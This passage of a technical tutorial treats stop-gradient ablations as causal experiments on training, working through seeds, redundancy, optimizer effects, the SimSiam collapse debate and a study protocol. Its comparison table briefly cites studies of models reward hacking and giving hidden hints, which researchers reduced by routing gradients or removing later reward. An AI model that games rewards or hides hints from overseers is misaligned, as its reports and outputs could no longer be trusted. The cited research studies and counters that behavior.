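Let Y₁(s) be the behavior score after ordinary training with random seed s, and Y₀(s) the score after training with the path cut. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The quantity to estimate is

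Δ = average over seeds of [Y₁(s) − Y₀(s)].

Suppose a robot succeeds in 70%, 74% and 66% of trials after three ordinary runs, and in 61%, 68% and 63% after the matching runs with the path cut. The differences are 9, 6 and 3 points, so the estimated effect is their mean, 6 points. Their standard deviation is 3, which gives a standard error of 3/√3 ≈ 1.7 and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 13.5. The interval includes zero, so we can't rule out no effect from these three pairs of runs, even though the success rate was higher with the path intact in every pair.

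The cut is an intervention on training. Because the experimenter decides which runs have the path, no hidden difference between the runs can explain both the cut and the behavior, as one could in a comparison of two published models. If Δ clearly differs from zero, the path affected this behavior in this network, with this data and these settings.

Δ doesn't establish that the signal is sufficient to produce the behavior, because both versions of the network have everything else that training provides. The signal may help only in combination with another loss. Δ also doesn't identify the mechanism, because the path could produce the same difference by teaching a feature, keeping training stable or limiting the damage from another loss.

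### The runs diverge after the first update

The two versions have the same forward pass only while their weights are the same. In the earlier toy network with a trunk weight w and a head weight v, a cut between loss B and w does not change the formula for v's gradient, w(vw−6). With both weights starting at 1, this gradient is −5 in both runs. After one step of size 0.1, v is 1.5 in both, but w is 1.6 in the ordinary run and 1.1 in the cut run. The gradient for v is now −5.76 in the ordinary run and −4.79 in the cut run, so the cut changes how the head learns even though it does not block the head's gradient.

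Δ therefore measures the total effect of the cut, including all later changes in the other gradients. To better isolate the blocked gradient's own contribution, an experimenter can start both runs from a shared checkpoint, cut the path in one of them for a short period, and compare them soon afterward. But this comparison can't show where features already in the checkpoint came from.

### Substitute routes and redundancy

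Suppose that either of two signals, A and B, can teach a behavior by itself. The table shows how often the behavior appears.

| | B's path open | B's path cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A's path open** | 90% | 90% |
| **A's path cut** | 90% | 10% |

Cutting signal A or signal B alone changes nothing, but cutting both lowers performance by 80 points. An experimenter who made only single cuts would wrongly conclude that both signals were irrelevant.

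Signals that work only together create the opposite problem. If the behavior appeared 90% of the time with both paths open and 10% otherwise, cutting either path would lower the rate by 80 points. The two effects would add up to 160 points, although cutting both paths would lower the rate by only 80. A two-by-two design distinguishes the two situations through the interaction, which is the rate with both paths open, minus the rates with each path cut alone, plus the rate with both cut. The interaction is −80 points for the redundant signals and +80 for the signals that work only together.

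Redundancy can develop without anyone designing it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with eight attention heads in its second layer. Accuracy was about 98% both when they deleted the strongest of these heads from the trained model and when they kept only that head and deleted the other seven. They warn that deleting components one at a time can hide a function that a component performs. Cutting gradient paths one at a time can likewise hide a path's contribution to what the model learns.

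### Optimizer effects

Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so removing a training signal can shrink the gradient without shrinking the step. Suppose one signal sends a weight a constant gradient of 1 and another sends a constant gradient of 2. The total is 3, and Adam moves the weight by η · 3/√9 = η, where η is the learning rate. If the experimenter removes the gradient of 2, Adam still moves the weight by η · 1/√1 = η. The remaining signal's contribution therefore rises from η/3 to η. In plain gradient descent, the step would have shrunk from 3η to η, and the remaining signal would have contributed η in both cases.

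Under Adam, cutting one signal's gradient also raises the effective learning rate of the remaining signals. If the behavior changes, the cause may be the missing signal or the stronger influence of the others.

A cut made partway through training has a temporary effect in the other direction. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a common setting in which the average of squared gradients keeps 99.9% of its old value at each update. With that setting, the step in this example would fall to about 0.34η soon after the cut, then recover to only 0.50η after 1,000 updates and 0.85η after 3,000. A short fine-tuning run could end before Adam had adjusted.

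One remedy is to compute the full gradient in both versions and use it for the update's denominator, while only the open paths contribute to the numerator. The remaining signal then moves the weight by η · 1/√9 = η/3, as it did before the cut. Ward and colleagues scaled their gradient-routing updates this way.

### Updates that follow no loss

A cut can also leave semi-gradient updates that descend no loss and never settle. Take two weights, a and b. The loss ab trains only a, and the loss −ab trains only b, because a stop-gradient detaches each loss from the other weight. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

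a ← a − 0.1b and b ← b + 0.1a.

Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the weights circle the origin about once every 63 steps, and each circle ends about 37% farther from it than it began. Without the stop-gradients, the two losses would cancel and neither weight would move. A behavior that depended on the sign of a would appear or disappear according to when the experimenter stopped training.

Large networks can also fail to converge. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained video models for 300,000 steps with a method that relies on a stop-gradient. The weights showed no sign of converging, although accuracy on a classification task rose for a time. For runs like these, a score from one chosen step can mislead, so the whole learning curve is better evidence.

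### Tuning, seeds and noisy evaluation

Suppose a robot succeeds about half the time, and its true success rate varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing one trained model in 150 trials adds a sampling error of 4.1 points, for a total standard error of √(5² + 4.1²) ≈ 6.5 points. Running 1,500 trials on the same model reduces the total only to 5.2, because the variation between seeds remains. Training five models and testing each in 150 trials reduces it to 2.9, with half as many trials in total.

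The error for a difference between two versions is about 1.4 times the error for one version, unless runs with the same seed tend to score alike. Matching the seeds reduces the error only to the extent that the runs still have similar scores after their training diverges.

Tuning can bias the comparison in either direction. Settings chosen for the ordinary network may suit the cut network badly and lower its score. But trying five settings for the cut network and reporting only the best result inflates its score. If all five settings are equally good and the run-to-run standard deviation is 5 points, the best of the five runs will be on average 5.8 points above the true mean.

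Researchers can legitimately use the same settings for both versions, to isolate the effect of the cut, or tune each version separately, to test how well the network can do without the path. In either case, a final comparison on new seeds removes the advantage of a lucky tuning run.

### Probes and behavior

A linear probe can become more accurate without the policy behaving any better. In real-robot tests, Kim and colleagues trained probes to estimate a container's position from the activations of policies with different forecasting heads. They also counted how often each policy succeeded when a pot was in an unfamiliar position.

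| Version | Probe error | Success with unfamiliar pot positions |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 57.0 mm | 39% |
| 256 special tokens | 49.5 mm | 30% |
| Vision tokens | 49.2 mm | 64% |

Forecasting from special tokens made the container's position easier to decode but didn't make the robot more successful. The vision-token policy had almost the same probe error and more than twice the success rate. Each success rate comes from 33 trials, so the difference between 39% and 30% could be noise, but the results show no sign of the improvement we would expect from the probe error alone.

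Other probes tracked behavior better. Across 12 policies trained in simulation, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between how well a probe decoded an object's future movement and how often the policy succeeded after objects had moved. This doesn't establish that the decoded information caused the success, because the policies differed in other ways and nobody changed that information directly.

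The reverse can also happen. In Rofin and colleagues' story models, myopic training raised the loss but barely changed the grammar probe results.

### A solid effect with a disputed explanation

Researchers can establish what effect a stop-gradient has without agreeing on why it has that effect, as in self-supervised image learning. There, the stop-gradient is part of ordinary training, and the ablation removes it.

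Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, introduced a method called SimSiam, which learns from images without labels. It makes two random views of an image, for example by cropping it and changing its colors. The same encoder, f, turns each view into a list of numbers, and a small predictor, h, tries to guess one list from the other. The loss is

−cos(h(f(x₁)), sg(f(x₂))),

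averaged with the same loss for the views in the opposite roles. An encoder could reach the lowest possible loss, −1, by collapsing to the same output for every image.

Chen and He removed only the stop-gradient from SimSiam and kept the architecture and all other settings the same. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's features then identified 0.1% of ImageNet images correctly, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Ordinary SimSiam reached 67.7%, with stable results over five trials. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached −1 and the outputs no longer varied between images. These measurements matter because a network whose training diverges can also score at chance.

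The stop-gradient isn't sufficient, however. When Chen and He removed the predictor but kept the stop-gradient, accuracy was again 0.1%. Without a predictor, the combined gradient of the two halves of the loss is half what it would be without the stop-gradient, so the stop-gradient only halves the learning rate.

**Alternating optimization.** Chen and He suggest that SimSiam implicitly optimizes two sets of variables. One is the encoder's weights, θ. The other has a target, ηₓ, for every image x. The loss is

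L(θ, η) = average of ‖f_θ(view of x) − ηₓ‖².

Training would alternate between improving θ with the targets fixed and setting each target to the average output over all views of its image. Because the targets are constants while θ changes, no gradient passes through them, which is what the stop-gradient does. In practice SimSiam computes the target from a single view, and the predictor may make up for the missing average.

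Two experiments fit this hypothesis. Training still worked when Chen and He held the targets fixed for many steps at a time, and a version with a moving average of past targets reached 55.0% accuracy without a predictor. But they state that the hypothesis doesn't explain why training doesn't collapse. The collapsed solution, a constant encoder with constant targets, also gives L = 0.

**Learning dynamics.** Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, instead followed how the weights of a linear network change during training. A version of their model with single numbers shows the main idea. Let each image be one number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each view add independent noise with variance 0.25. The encoder multiplies a view by w, the predictor multiplies the result by p, and the loss is ½(pw·x₁ − w·x₂)². On average,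 the gradient for w has two parts:

- through the predictor: pw(1.25p − 1)
- through the target: w(1.25 − p).

At w = p = 0.5, the predictor part of the gradient is −0.094 and the target part is 0.375. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the predictor part increases w and the target part decreases it. The target part is larger, so w shrinks. The same happens from any starting point, because the two parts sum to w[(p−1)² + 0.25(p²+1)], which has the same sign as w for every p. Without a stop-gradient, w therefore shrinks to zero and every image gets the same output.

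The stop-gradient removes the target part of the gradient. If w and p learn at the same rate, both then rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and stay there. The loss also rises, from 0.07 to 0.14, so the updates aren't minimizing it. If we remove the predictor by fixing p at 1, the remaining part of the gradient is 0.25w, and w shrinks to zero despite the stop-gradient. The model reproduces both of Chen and He's ablations.

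Tian and colleagues prove the general linear version under a condition that keeps the shrinking force from fading. Their theory also led to a method that sets the predictor directly from statistics of its input instead of training it. They tested the method in BYOL, a close relative of SimSiam whose targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. It reached 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for the usual two-layer one. A successful new method is better evidence for a mechanism than a fit to known results, although a linear model can't capture everything in a deep network.

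In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues challenged the idea that the predictor replaces a missing average. They removed the predictor and averaged the target over 10 or 25 views of each image. This should have prevented collapse if the average were what mattered, but the network still collapsed.

A short calculation suggests why. When each target is the exact average of an image's outputs across its views, the loss L measures how much those outputs vary. The gradient with the targets detached is then exactly the gradient of that variation. A constant encoder reduces the variation to zero, so nothing in the update prevents collapse.

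Zhang and colleagues also moved the stop-gradient from the target to the predictor's input, so that the encoder learned only through the target. This network collapsed too, scoring 1% compared with 66.6% for ordinary SimSiam in their tests. In the one-number model, the moved stop-gradient keeps only the part of the gradient that shrinks w. A stop-gradient somewhere in the network is therefore not enough to prevent collapse.

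In their own explanation, each output is the average over all images plus a remainder specific to the image. They argue that SimSiam's gradient pushes outputs away from the shared average and makes the output dimensions less redundant. The argument rests on a conjecture that their experiments support but don't prove. It may also be compatible with Tian and colleagues' account, since that account describes how the weights respond to the gradient rather than the gradient's direction.

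Ponce and colleagues later proved that SimSiam's updates are not, in general, the gradient of any smooth function of the network's weights. They also showed that linear networks always collapse when trained without the stop-gradient, and their proof doesn't need Tian and colleagues' extra assumptions. With the stop-gradient, non-collapsed solutions are generally stable once training gets close to them, but some simulations still collapsed. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) finds that combining a stop-gradient with a shared projection layer also allows stable non-collapsed solutions in an even simpler model, whose only parameters are the representations themselves.

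Self-supervised learning doesn't require a stop-gradient in general, since other methods avoid collapse without one. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) adds a loss that pushes the outputs toward a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. The loss is measured along many random directions and penalizes constant outputs. A large vision transformer trained with it reached 79% on ImageNet, though this score can't be fairly compared with SimSiam's because the network and training differ.

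None of this weakens the original claim that removing the stop-gradient causes SimSiam to collapse. The dispute is about the mechanism, which the ablation alone could not have identified.

### Cutting, attributing and clamping

Two other methods also examine how training produces a behavior, but they answer different questions.

| Method | What the experimenter does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient ablation | Retrains the network without one gradient path | Would the behavior be different without this path? |
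| Attribution along one run | Divides every update in an ordinary run into parts | How much did each part move the feature toward its final value? |
| Clamping | Fixes chosen activations throughout training | How would the rest of the network learn if this part always gave a certain output? |

Attribution and ablation can give different answers without contradicting each other. If two redundant signals each supply half of the updates that build a feature, attribution gives each of them half the credit. Ablating either one alone has no effect, because the other is enough to build the feature.

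Singh and colleagues used clamping to study induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it. Their model saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third image that matched one of the first two. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to read them from the context. For a while, it guessed between the two labels it had seen and was right half the time. Then induction heads formed and accuracy quickly rose to nearly 100%.

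In one experiment, only one of the eight second-layer heads was kept on throughout training. The model learned the task whichever head was kept, but somewhat later than with all eight. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but weren't necessary for it. Neither deleting heads from the trained model nor comparing final scores could have shown this.

Singh and colleagues clamped smaller parts of the computation and traced the sudden improvement to three interacting subcircuits. One subcircuit copies the chosen label to the output, a step that earlier work had often assumed was easy to learn.

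Unlike a stop-gradient, clamping lets the experimenter supply a component's ideal output from the start, and so test whether that component is limiting the others. But clamping changes the forward pass, so the network gets different information as well as different gradients.

Kim and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they added a direct connection from each image patch to the special token that forecasts the patch's future. With the connection at one-fifth strength, the forecast score rose from 0.3% to 40.3%. The connection gave the forecast head more information and also gave the head's errors a new route back to the patches. To separate these effects, they switched the connection off after training, and the score fell to 19.7%. About half of the improvement remained without the extra information, so training with the connection had changed what the rest of the network learned.

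### The earlier cases against the checks

In the table, "not an issue" means that the cut blocks every gradient route from the loss into the trunk, including any through tied weights.

| Case and result | Forward pass matched at the start | Shuffled, factorial or other control | Tied weights handled | Repeats | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: myopic GPT-2 had a loss 0.12 higher | Yes | No | No | No spread reported | Behavior (loss) |
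| Rofin and colleagues: myopic accuracy on Conditioned Majority fell from 99% to 76% | Yes | Two-by-two | Yes, by untying | 10 seeds | Behavior and probes |
| Hafner and colleagues: DreamerV2 did worse in 51 of 55 games without image gradients | Yes | Separate cuts only | Not an issue | Few seeds, 55 games | Behavior |
| Driess and colleagues: insulated robots followed instructions better | Yes, compared with joint training | Partly crossed with language data | Not an issue, but action tokens were a substitute route | 10 episodes per task | Behavior |
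| Choghari and colleagues: insulation added about 6 points of success | Yes | Two-by-two | Not an issue | 1 run per version | Behavior |
| Hancock and colleagues: the open path did better in 9 of 10 comparisons | Yes | Factorial | Not an issue | 1 run per version | Behavior |
| Kim and colleagues: correctly routed gradients improved position decoding | Yes | Blocked and shuffled | Yes, with separate weights | 5 seeds | Forecasts and probes |
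| Wang, Chai and colleagues: a detached prediction head raised math accuracy from 47.7% to 58.9% | Yes | Other head losses | Not an issue | 2 models | Behavior |
| Cobbe and colleagues: value gradients could wait for a separate phase | No, one network compared with two | No | Not fully cut | 16 games | Behavior |
| Clark and colleagues: short reward paths gave the best images | Yes | Several path lengths | No | A second study disagreed | Reward-model score |
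| Li, Pandey and Chen: shared weights made hacking depend on how many prompts a shortcut fit | Yes | Shortcut varied in both versions | Yes, with separate copies | 10 seeds | Behavior |
| Ward and colleagues: removing an adapter nearly ended hacking only after routing | Mostly | Unrouted control | Yes, with separate adapters | 8 seeds and 3 seeds | Behavior |
| Krueger and colleagues: copying successful learners led to cooperation | No gradient path cut | Context swapping | Not relevant | 30 runs of one test | Behavior |
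| Farquhar, Varma and colleagues: removing later reward ended the hidden hints | Yes | Later credit restored | No | 5 seeds | Behavior |
| Chen and He: SimSiam collapsed without its stop-gradient | Yes | Predictor removed separately | Not relevant | 5 trials with the stop-gradient | Probe and direct check for collapse |

A missing check matters more in some rows than in others. More seeds would hardly change the conclusion about DreamerV2's image gradients, but they could easily change the result of a robot comparison in which each version was run once and the scores differ by a few points.

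Kim and colleagues' small encoder gives the best control over where the gradient goes, but they measured only forecasts and probes in that experiment. They suggest incorporating the encoder into complete robot policies as future work.

### A protocol for a new study

1. **Define the effect.** Choose one measured behavior and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. **List the routes.** Look for every way the signal could reach the weights, including tied weights, other losses that carry the same information, and any data collection or model selection that depends on the signal.
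3. **Check the cut before training.** Both versions should give the same outputs from the same weights. The gradient should be zero along the blocked path and unchanged everywhere else.
4. **Add a shuffled version where possible.** If x is the list of activations where the path will be cut, replace it with

   y = Px + sg(x − Px).

A stop-gradient ablation can support a causal claim about a training signal if it changes the gradient but leaves the forward value x the same. When the gradient returns through a map P, setting P to the identity gives ordinary training, setting it to zero blocks the gradient, and setting it to a random reordering sends each error to the wrong place. If another signal could teach the same behavior, the experiment needs all four combinations of keeping or cutting the two paths. Every version should get the same number of tuning runs, and the final comparison should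 use new seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and d is the smallest difference that matters, roughly 8(s/d)² pairs of runs give an 80% chance of detecting d. With s and d both at 6 points, that means eight pairs, and one or two more would be prudent with so few. Repeating some of the cut runs with Adam's denominator computed from the full gradient tests the optimizer's role in the result. The evidence for the claim should come from behavior measured throughout training, on test data that played no part in tuning, with probes used only to investigate how the effect came about.
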